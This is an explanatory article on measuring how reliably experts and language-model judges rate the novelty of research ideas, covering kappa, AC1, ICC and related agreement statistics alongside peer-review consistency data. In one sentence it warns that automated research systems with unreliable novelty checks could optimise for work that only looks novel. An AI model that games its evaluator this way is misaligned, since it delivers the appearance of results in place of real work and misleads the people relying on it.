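# How reliably people and AI systems judge novelty and originality

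## Novelty, originality and who judges them

Journals, funders and patent offices have to decide whether a piece of work is new. Referees score papers for novelty, patent examiners compare applications with earlier inventions, and psychologists rate the answers in creativity tests for originality. Researchers now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for some of these judgments. Some let the model judge alone, while others use it alongside a panel of experts or ask a person to approve its judgments.

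### Definitions

Novelty is how far a piece of work differs from what existed before it. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collects several ways a research idea can be novel. It can introduce a previously unknown element, such as a new alloy. It can combine known elements in an untried way, as the first wheeled suitcase did, or apply a known element in a new context, as doctors did when they treated arthritis with a malaria drug. An evaluator therefore can't show that an idea is old just by finding all its elements in earlier literature.

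People often use "originality" to mean novelty, and Schopf and Färber acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Creativity researchers use the word more narrowly, for how unusual a response is compared with other people's responses to the same task, rather than with earlier work. If a hundred people list uses for a brick, "doorstop" is a common answer and "grind it up for pigment" is a rare one.

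Non-obviousness comes from patent law. An idea is non-obvious if a competent person who knew the earlier work would have been unlikely to think of it. A bicycle in a colour that no maker has ever used is new, but any bicycle maker could have thought of it.

None of these terms means that an idea is good. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. She also distinguishes two kinds of novelty. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, however many people had it earlier. An idea is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. *Creativity in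 a nutshell*, another of her essays, gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark took imagination even though Shakespeare had made the same comparison before her.

Referees and patent examiners care about historical novelty. Boden's qualifier "so far as we know" is important here because they judge an idea new when a search finds no precedent, and a better search can overturn that judgment.

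### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has a list of research papers' true novelty to check judgments against. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) argue that no such list could exist, because a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. They write the score as $s(P, C)$, where $P$ is the paper and $C$ is the pool of earlier papers. Adding an exact copy of $P$ to $C$ should lower the score, even though $P$ has not changed.

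Evaluators therefore need to specify which existing work an idea should be compared with. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) to review short research proposals, and told them to count every paper that had appeared online before July 2024 as existing work. In practice, reviewers compared each proposal with what they had read or could find, and the average review took 32 minutes. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to justify a complaint about novelty.

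The reviewers scored novelty from 1 to 10, using a form that defined most of the scores. A 5 meant that an idea differed somewhat from existing ideas, but not enough for a new paper. A 6 meant that the differences were probably enough, an 8 meant major differences from all existing ideas, and a 10 meant that the idea was also "very interesting and clever". The scale thus combines difference from earlier work with a guess about whether that difference is enough for a paper and, at the top, with something close to non-obviousness.

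Researchers use scores like these as the reference standard for testing automatic evaluators. Schopf and Färber took theirs from peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose referees rated the novelty of submissions on a numerical scale in 2022 and 2023. They averaged the ratings and regrouped them into five levels for 1,381 ideas. A developer who reports that a model judges novelty accurately usually means that it agrees with people like these referees. Citation counts are a common substitute, but as Liu and Zhai object, using them confuses novelty with impact.

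Liu and Zhai propose a way to test evaluators without human scores. They change the pool in a controlled way, for instance by adding a paper's own claims to it, and check whether the evaluator's score moves in the right direction. These tests can rule out evaluators that don't measure novelty adequately, but an evaluator that passes may still be a poor judge, so most studies still use expert opinion.

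### Reliability and validity

Suppose a teacher marks stories for originality by counting the words. A week later she marks the same pile again and gives every story the same mark, and a colleague who follows her rule gives the same marks too. Her marking is perfectly reliable, or consistent, but it has almost no validity because it measures length. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure this consistency and cannot by themselves show that she is counting words.

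Si and colleagues worry that even if language models came to agree with people as well as people agree with one another, the result might be less variance but more bias. The models would be more consistent than human reviewers but would rely on features of the text that have no real connection with quality. Inconsistency is harmful too. A thoughtful judge whose marks vary with her mood may be right on average over many readings, but an author learns little from any single mark.

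### Language models as judges

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. It becomes an LLM judge when someone gives it a piece of work and criteria and asks for a score or a choice. In Schopf and Färber's test, a typical set-up, the model receives an idea, laid out as problem, objective and approach, together with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. It must return a level from 1 to 5 with a written justification.

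A pointwise judge scores one item at a time, as in that test, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Si and colleagues tried both methods on conference papers and found that models were poorly calibrated when asked directly for a score or a decision, but did better at comparisons. Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

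Comparisons only rank items, so Si and colleagues turned them into scores with a Swiss tournament, a format used at many chess events. Each round pairs items with similar totals, and the winner of each pair gains a point. After five rounds on 1,200 ICLR papers, the top ten had an average score of 6.42 from their human reviewers, and the bottom ten averaged 4.69.

Conference acceptance is not a measure of novelty, and the advantage of pairwise judging did not carry over consistently when Si and colleagues asked the models to tell the best-reviewed quarter of the proposals in their own study from the worst-reviewed quarter. Switching from pointwise to pairwise judging raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 51.7% to 53.3% but lowered GPT-4o's from 50.0% to 45.0%. Both models date from 2024, and their results don't show how accurate current models are.

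### From candidate to decision

Novelty judgements are usually part of a longer process. A person or a model produces a candidate. An evaluator then does a prior-art check, searching for earlier work that already contains the idea and comparing the candidate with it. One or more judges score the candidate, and their scores are combined, often by a plain average. A person may then approve or reject the result (human sign-off). The verdict determines which candidates are pursued, or serves as a reward in training, where developers adjust a model to produce more of what scored well.

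The study by Si and colleagues followed most of these steps. Their program generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%, and expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals. For the prior-art check, it retrieved the ten most relevant papers for each proposal. A language model compared the proposal with each paper, and the program discarded the proposal if any paper was equivalent. This check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of the proposals. The Swiss tournament ranked the rest.

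The researchers did not fully trust the tournament that ranked the program's ideas, so the first author also selected 49 himself. Only 17 of them matched the tournament's 49. The 79 experts then reviewed both selections and 49 ideas by human researchers without knowing which was which. On average, they scored the human ideas 4.84 for novelty, the tournament's selection 5.64 and the first author's selection 5.81.

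An early mistake in such a process is hard to repair. If the prior-art check wrongly discards a proposal, no later judge sees it, and if it passes an old idea as new, later judges may have no reason to search again. Liu and Zhai point out that automated research systems use novelty checks to decide which ideas to pursue, and that if the checks are unreliable, the systems could optimise for work that only looks novel.

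### A worked case: opinion pooling

"Probabilistic Opinion Pooling for QA" is one of the proposals that Si and colleagues' experts scored. It proposes a question-answering (QA) system for questions on which the available sources conflict. Each source yields a probability for each possible answer, and the system would combine these into one weighted distribution.

The technique is old. Stone introduced opinion pools in 1961, as *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) recounts. The standard version, the linear opinion pool, is a weighted average, as *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) sets out. With $n$ experts, the pooled probability of an answer $a$ is

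$$p(a)=w_1\,p_1(a)+w_2\,p_2(a)+\dots+w_n\,p_n(a),$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives to the answer and $w_i$ the weight of that expert. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. If one source gives an answer a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.4 and the two count equally, the pool gives 0.6. Researchers still carry the formula into new settings: *CUSP* (2026) uses it to combine the answers of several AI models, and describes it as classical. On Schopf and Färber's five-level scale, a known approach in a new context belongs at level 3, the middle.

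The experts' average was also near the middle, 5.67 out of 10. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, compared the experts' scores with those of six language models and of an automatic method of their own. The method starts with a language model that splits a proposal into linked claims. For each claim $v$, the program then searches a database of 259,340 AI papers from 1993 to 2024 and records $s(v)$, the similarity of the closest match. The novelty of the idea $I$ is

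$$N(I)=1-\frac{\sum_{v} s(v)\,\tilde{w}(v)}{\sum_{v}\tilde{w}(v)},$$

where the weight $\tilde{w}(v)$ runs from 0.5 to 2 and is larger for claims that connect many others. The less the search finds, the higher the score. A new idea and a failed search look the same in this formula.

Liu and colleagues print the result beside that for a second proposal, on defending language models against hostile prompts, where the method did well.

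| Evaluator | Opinion pooling | Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (average) | 5.67 | 5.50 |
| Automatic method | 9.79 | 5.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 9 |

The 9.79 came from a mismatch of names. The proposal used the term "probabilistic opinion pooling" and described the method as inspired by social choice theory (the study of how groups combine preferences), while the older literature uses "linear opinion pooling". The search found a relevant paper for the problem, on ambiguous questions, with a similarity of 0.760. For the method, it returned a 2015 paper on combining belief functions, at 0.635, and missed the earlier work the technique comes from, because searches have trouble with changed terms. The program had also split the proposal into 13 claims, 8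 of which were intermediate steps of reasoning. Most of those 8 had weak matches, which the formula counted as novelty. The database begins in 1993, so it could not have included Stone's own paper, and the search depended on later papers that use the standard name.

The best matches for the opinion-pooling proposal were only 0.06 to 0.10 lower in similarity than those for the other proposal, yet its final score was near-perfect and more than four points higher. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they convert $N(I)$ to a ten-point scale, and the conversion may have magnified the error.

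The language models came closer, but the table is weak evidence that they understood the proposal. Five of the six gave both proposals the same score. The experts also rated the two almost equally, so a model that gave every proposal the same score would look just as good here. The case isn't typical of the automatic method either, because Liu and colleagues chose it to illustrate a failure. Across the 93 ideas they tested, the method tracked the experts' scores about as well as GPT-5 Mini did.

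The experts' average of 5.67 is also somewhat uncertain. Each idea had two to four reviewers, and only three whole-number scores can average 5.67, so a one-point change by one reviewer would have shifted the standard by a third of a point. Pairs of experts who scored the same idea in this set differed by 1.80 points on average, while the automatic method missed the experts' average by 4.12.

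## How agreement between evaluators is measured

When two of Si and colleagues' experts scored the same idea, their scores differed by 1.80 points on average. That gap means little by itself. Two people picking whole numbers at random from 1 to 10 would differ by 3.3 points on average, but only by 1.25 if they picked from 4 to 7. Most measures of agreement therefore compare the evaluators with a baseline, usually the agreement expected by chance. Xie (2013) notes that different measures often give conflicting results on the same data, so readers need to know what each one calculates.

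### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one verdict is very common. Suppose two referees each call 90% of papers "not novel" and choose which ones at random. They will agree on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of the papers by chance.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

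$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k},$$

where $p_{1k}$ is the share of items that evaluator 1 puts in category $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for evaluator 2. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that the evaluators agree no more often than their overall rates would produce by luck. The two random referees get 0. If they had read the papers and agreed on 91%, they would have covered 9 of the 18 points between luck and perfection, for a kappa of 0.5.

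Researchers often describe these values in words, usually with Landis and Koch's labels. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

### The kappa paradox

Percent agreement can be high even when kappa is near zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for which 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' referees wrote some of the reviews, and three AI models wrote the rest. A scientist judged whether each criticism was correct, with instructions to mark it incorrect if there was even slight doubt.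 The scientists then rated correct criticisms for significance and, unless they were too minor, for the evidence behind them. A second scientist independently did the same work on 27 of the papers, so 908 criticisms have two verdicts on correctness.

| Criticisms written by | Number | Agreement on correctness | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI models | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
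| Both | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |

For the human reviewers' criticisms, solving kappa's formula for the chance agreement gives

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.847-0.12}{1-0.12}\approx0.83.$$

Two scientists who each called about 90% of the criticisms correct would agree about 83% of the time by chance. They actually agreed about 2 percentage points more often, out of a possible 17, so their agreement after correcting for chance was 2 divided by 17, or 0.12.

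The last column is Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give it as

$$\mathrm{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_g}{1-p_g},\qquad p_g=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}\pi_k(1-\pi_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings in category $k$. This estimate never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as one category becomes more common. When 90% of verdicts are "correct", kappa's formula puts luck at more than 80% and AC1's puts it below 20%. With two categories and equal rates, the two estimates add up to 1.

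The 84.7% agreement means that a second scientist would usually give the same verdict as the first, but the kappa of 0.12 means that the scientists barely agreed about which criticisms were incorrect. AC1 treats most of the shared "correct" verdicts as real agreement about easy cases. That is reasonable if the scientists examined each criticism and found it sound, but it overstates their agreement if they said "correct" by default. Two scientists who marked 90% of the criticisms correct at random would get an AC1 of almost 0.8, close to the 0.81 in the table.

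The published figures can be used to estimate how often the two scientists gave the same verdict. If both called the same share of the human reviewers' criticisms correct, they agreed that about 470 of the 568 were correct and about 11 were incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 87. When one scientist found a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time. For the AI models' criticisms, the same calculation gives just over half. Kappa reflects this difference, but percent agreement and AC1 are nearly the same for the human and AI criticisms. The scientists may have found the models' mistakes easier to recognise. But the AI reviews also had a distinctive layout, so a shared suspicion of AI text could have raised the agreement.

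Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure and used the Landis and Koch labels to describe its values for correctness as "almost perfect". According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, those labels are inappropriate for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's. The weak agreement about incorrect criticisms matters because one of the study's main findings is that the AI models were less often correct (82% to 86% of their criticisms, on average per paper) than the best human reviewer of each paper (92%). Random mistakes by the assessors would tend to shrink such a gap rather than create it, but one verdict of "incorrect" is weak evidence that a particular criticism is wrong.

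Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1, based on a similar case, but the counts in that case give reason to doubt the advice. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 48 of the trials (84.2%), yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator never answered "community", and the other two did so four and six times. All ten of those answers fell within the nine trials without a unanimous verdict, so two evaluators agreed on "community" exactly once. The low kappa was therefore appropriate for anyone trying to find the community trials.

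Novelty ratings are often just as lopsided, since few papers are highly novel. A study that reports agreement on them should include the full table of ratings so readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Graded scales and larger panels

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so a referee who scores an idea 4 out of 5 is as far from a colleague's 5 as from a 1. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps count for more:

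$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that received level $i$ from one evaluator and $j$ from the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance $|i-j|$ and quadratic weights use its square.

The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Suppose two referees each sort the same 24 ideas into three levels of novelty, with eight ideas in each level. They agree on 12 ideas and are one level apart on the other 12. Their kappa is 0.25 without weights, 0.44 with linear weights and 0.63 with quadratic weights. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same ratings therefore show fair, moderate or substantial agreement depending on the weights, so a weighted kappa means little unless the study reports which weights it used.

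Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. If each of $N$ items has $R$ ratings, and $R_{ik}$ of item $i$'s ratings fall in category $k$, then

$$\kappa_F=\frac{\bar P-\sum_k\pi_k^2}{1-\sum_k\pi_k^2},\qquad \bar P=\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_k\frac{R_{ik}(R_{ik}-1)}{R(R-1)}.$$

Fleiss' kappa uses $\bar P$, the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Different people may rate different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings. Like unweighted Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels and falls when one category dominates.

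Krippendorff's alpha copes with missing ratings and with any kind of scale:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, regardless of item. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings. Alpha can be used when the number of ratings per item varies, as in Si and colleagues' data, where each idea had two to four reviewers. Alpha also depends on which ideas are rated. If all the ideas in a set are about equally novel, two ratings of one idea differ nearly as much as ratings of different ideas, and alpha is close to zero even when the raters are careful.

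Percent agreement on a graded scale is hard to compare with percent agreement on a yes-or-no question, because raters agree by chance less often when there are more levels and the ratings are spread more evenly across them. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed on 59.9% of their three-level significance ratings and 85.8% of their verdicts on correctness, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were similar at 0.31 and 0.28.

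### Intraclass correlation and the number of raters

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items. In its simplest version, the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ is

$$x_{ij}=\mu+t_i+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $t_i$ is how far the item's long-run average score lies from that mean, and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's error. If $t$ has variance $\sigma_t^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the reliability of one rater and the reliability of the average of $k$ raters are

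$$r_1=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad r_k=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}.$$

In *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, Bornmann (2014) explains that a single-rater ICC of 0.4 means that two ratings of the same manuscript have a correlation of 0.4 or, equivalently, that the manuscripts account for 40% of the variance in the ratings.

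Like alpha, the ICC depends on the set of items. If the errors and the ideas each have a variance of 2, the single-rater ICC is 0.5. If an organiser then removes the best and worst ideas, leaving a set with a variance of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.2 even though the error variance is unchanged.

Studies also differ over whether a harsh rater's low marks count as error. If one referee scores three ideas 3, 5 and 7 and another scores them 5, 7 and 9, the consistency ICC is 1, because both referees see the same differences between the ideas. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. The consistency version works when the same raters score everything and only the order matters. When different people score different ideas, an idea can score low just because its reviewer was harsh, so absolute agreement is the better measure.

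The average of several raters is more reliable than one rater because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the error variance by $k$ and rewriting the result in terms of $r_1$ gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

Take a single-rater ICC of 0.34, the average that Bornmann cites from a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review. Three raters reach

$$r_3=\frac{3\times0.34}{1+2\times0.34}\approx0.61.$$

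To find how many raters are needed for a reliability of 0.80, the formula can be solved for $k$:

$$k=\frac{0.80\,(1-0.34)}{0.34\,(1-0.80)}\approx7.8,$$

so a panel needs eight. Few journals or conferences have eight referees for a paper.

The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. If all the referees in a field overlook the same older literature, averaging more of their scores will not remove the shared error. The ICC counts this error as part of $t_i$ because the raters agree on it.

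A study can make its raters seem more reliable by reporting $r_k$, the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters, where the reader expects $r_1$, the reliability of a single rater. For the same reviews, reliability is 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the mean of three.

### Ranks, comparisons and distances

Selecting candidates requires the right order more than the right scores. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and calculates an ordinary correlation between them. Without ties it equals

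$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and $n$ is the number of items. Kendall's correlation uses pairs of items. If two evaluators put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Neither measure falls when a judge scores every idea three points too high. This doesn't matter for choosing the top ten, but with a fixed pass mark it lets through ideas that should fail. Ties are also a problem, because a five-level scale produces many of them and the usual variants of both measures treat them differently.

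Pairwise accuracy, $C/(C+D)$, is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the same order as the experts. Kendall's correlation on the same pairs is $\tau=2A-1$, where $A$ is the accuracy, so an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.40. Accuracy depends on which pairs are chosen. A judge will score higher when comparing the best papers with the worst than when comparing neighbours in the ranking, but a selector often has to compare neighbours near the cut-off.

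Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|m_i-y_i|.$$

Mean absolute error is easy to read because it is in the units of the scale, but it favors scores near the middle. Suppose experts put 60% of ideas at level 3 of 5, 15% each at levels 2 and 4, and 5% each at levels 1 and 5. A program that always answers 3 has a mean absolute error of only half a level.

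Macro-F1 exposes that program. For each level $c$, F1 combines the share of the judge's answers of $c$ that were right with the share of true $c$ items that the judge found:

$$F_{1,c}=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}.$$

$TP_c$ counts the items the judge correctly placed at level $c$, $FP_c$ counts those it wrongly placed there, and $FN_c$ counts items at level $c$ that it placed elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all levels. The program that always answers 3 gets 0.75 for that level and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.15. However, macro-F1 penalizes a miss by one level as much as a miss by four. Rare levels also count as much as common ones, so a few items at level 5 can change the result noticeably.

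### The human ceiling

Even a perfect judge of novelty would not match noisy expert scores exactly. Let $y$ be the experts' score, $t$ the long-run average that many such experts would give, and $m$ the judge's score. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, those errors add to the variance of $y$ but not to its covariance with $m$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{corr}(m,y)=\mathrm{corr}(m,t)\,\sqrt{r},$$

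where $r$ is the reliability of $y$. No correlation exceeds 1, so the ceiling is $\sqrt r$. With a single-rater ICC of 0.34, the most that a judge can expect is $\sqrt{0.34}\approx0.58$ against one expert and $\sqrt{0.61}\approx0.78$ against the mean of three.

A judge that correlates at 0.50 with the mean of three experts has therefore reached $0.50/0.78$, or about 0.64, of the maximum possible correlation. On the same assumptions, an individual expert would do worse, correlating at $\sqrt{0.34\times0.61}$, or about 0.45, with the mean of three others. Because an individual expert's score is noisy too, a model can beat individual experts at predicting a panel and still be well below that maximum.

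The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent of one another and of the judge's errors. A model trained on the reviews used in the test could exceed the ceiling by reproducing their noise. The reliability is itself an estimate, and it must come from ideas with a similar spread of novelty to those in the test. In a sample as small as the 93 ideas in *Navigating Ideation Space*, a correlation can easily be 0.1 too high or too low by chance. Because $t$ is the average opinion of experts like these, if they all give better-written proposals higher marks for novelty, a judge has to do the same to reach the ceiling.

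### Comparing a judge with a person

The leave-one-out baseline measures how closely each expert's scores match those of the other experts. A researcher compares one expert's scores with the average of the others' and repeats this for every expert. Including the expert in the average would inflate the agreement. With three raters and a single-rater ICC of 0.34, an expert's scores correlate at about 0.75 with an average that includes them, but at only 0.42 with the average of the other two. The model's scores should be compared with the same two-expert averages, because an average of three is less noisy and easier to predict.

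Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. Suppose three experts score an idea 5, 6 and 8. The test removes the expert who gave 8 and measures how far that score is from the remaining two, using the root of the average squared difference, which is 2.55. A model that answered 6 is only 0.71 away, so it wins on this idea. Over all ideas, the test calculates the share on which the model does at least as well as expert $j$, $A_j^{\text{model}}$, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model, $A_j^{\text{expert}}$. Ties count for both. The model beats expert $j$ if a significance test supports

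$$A_j^{\text{model}}>A_j^{\text{expert}}-\varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects that a model is cheaper than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd-workers. After a correction for testing several raters at once, the model passes if it beats at least half of them. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. To compare models, they average $A_j^{\text{model}}$ over the raters, which gives the probability that a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

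The allowance is generous enough that a model can trail every expert by more than ten percentage points and still pass, given enough items. Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024 and ten datasets, none of them about novelty. Nearly every model passed on judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. With plain instructions, none passed on comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries, where the human raters were experts. Two models passed on summaries once the prompt included four scored examples.

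Calderon and colleagues warn that a model may pass because the human raters are weak, and ask researchers to report how well the raters agree. The problem is serious at the reliability typical of peer review. For numerical scores, the ideal judge in this test predicts the raters' average for each item. When the raters are noisy, a program that gives every idea the same middling score can come close enough to that average to pass. If the scores follow a bell curve and the single-rater ICC is 0.34, the program's score is closer than the excluded expert's to the other two experts' scores on about 57% of ideas. With enough ideas, the program would pass without any allowance whenever the single-rater ICC is below 0.5.

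A newer version of the test would fail this program. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a panel of human ratings for each item. It then replaces one rating in each panel with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the panel's disagreement, $1-\alpha$, rises by no more than a small margin, by default 10%. With three raters and an alpha of 0.34, swapping in the constant score would cut alpha to about 0.17 and raise disagreement by a quarter.

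The newer test also doesn't need the same people to rate every item. This matters for novelty because Si and colleagues' 79 reviewers wrote fewer than four reviews each on average, far too few to test a model against one reviewer at a time. The test needs at least three ratings per item, so ideas with two reviewers would be excluded. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, Omar and colleagues found that models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgement for a model to preserve.

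### Separating the sources of error

A simple ICC puts all disagreement into one error term. Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, divides it by source, such as the rater, the occasion and the wording of the question. This helps in deciding which ratings to buy. Suppose several language models each score the same ideas several times. If every model does the same number of runs, the reliability of the average is

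$$G=\frac{\sigma_{\text{idea}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{idea}}^2+\sigma_{\text{idea}\times\text{model}}^2/n_m+\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/(n_m n_r)},$$

with $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs per model. The middle term is the tendency of particular models to favour particular ideas.

In an invented example, the variance is 4 for ideas, 3 for models' preferences and 2 for runs. Ten runs of one model then give a reliability of $4/(4+3+0.2)\approx0.56$, while one run each of three models gives $4/(4+1+0.67)\approx0.71$ with less than a third of the calls. Repeating a model reduces only the variation between its own runs. A researcher using only those ten runs would estimate reliability at $(4+3)/(4+3+0.2)\approx0.97$, because the model's stable preferences would look like differences between the ideas.

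### Consensus filtering

Some researchers build a test set only from items on which the human raters agreed. This removes wrong or arbitrary labels, but it also removes the hard cases. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 60 clear comparisons and on 55% of 40 contested ones. Its accuracy is 76% on all 100 comparisons, but 90% if the contested ones are removed. The higher figure applies only to new cases that are equally clear, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

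Filtering can also make an unbalanced test set more unbalanced. In the reconstruction of Kim and colleagues' verdicts on human reviewers' criticisms, removing the 87 disputed criticisms leaves about 470 correct and 11 incorrect. A program that called every remaining criticism correct would be right about 98% of the time. A study that filters should report how many items it removed and the judge's results on the full set.

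### Ranking systems and ranking single items

A judge can be good at comparing two idea-generating systems even if it is poor at comparing two individual ideas. Suppose it scores one system's ideas half a point higher on average, but its scores for each system's ideas have a standard deviation of 2 points. A random idea from the better system will score higher than a random idea from the other only about 57% of the time. If the judge averages its scores for 200 ideas from each system, the better system will have the higher average more than 99% of the time, because most of the variation between ideas cancels.

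A correlation between systems' average scores is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose the best idea from a set. The judge's scores could be unrelated to novelty among ideas from the same system and still rank the systems correctly. These correlations are also often uncertain because they are based on only a few systems. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference either. A judge that likes one system's prose style will favour that system, and scoring more ideas will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

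## How far human experts agree about novelty

Most studies of agreement between experts concern overall verdicts, such as whether a journal should publish a paper or a funder should support a project. These verdicts depend on soundness, importance and clarity as well as novelty, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about novelty. However, they cover tens of thousands of papers and proposals, while the figures below for agreement on novelty itself come from 98 short ideas.

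### Overall verdicts on papers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 agreement figures from 48 studies of journal reviewing, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The mean reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34. In the studies that reported Cohen's kappa instead, the mean was 0.17. Agreement did not differ significantly between the natural and social sciences.

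The 0.34 is approximate. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when their results looked good. When they gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. However, their method of averaging also pulled the 0.34 down. They took the square roots of 35 of the 44 figures, averaged them with the other nine, and squared the result. Those nine were ordinary correlations between reviewers. A correlation between two reviewers already equals the reliability of one, so the square roots of these figures were needed too.

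In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested how far whole committees agree by having two independent committees review each of a subset of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results. The kappas in the last row are calculated from its figures.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
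|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.34 |

About half of the list of accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had repeated its reviewing. The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and count them as agreements. Excluding them raises disagreement to 26.6% of papers and lowers kappa to 0.31, although the committees would probably have agreed to reject most of the 118.

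Many of the split decisions were close. The area chairs, who recommend a decision on each paper, had marked the recommendations that could have gone either way, and counting those as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions, so a committee can be unanimous just because it happened to draw like-minded reviewers.

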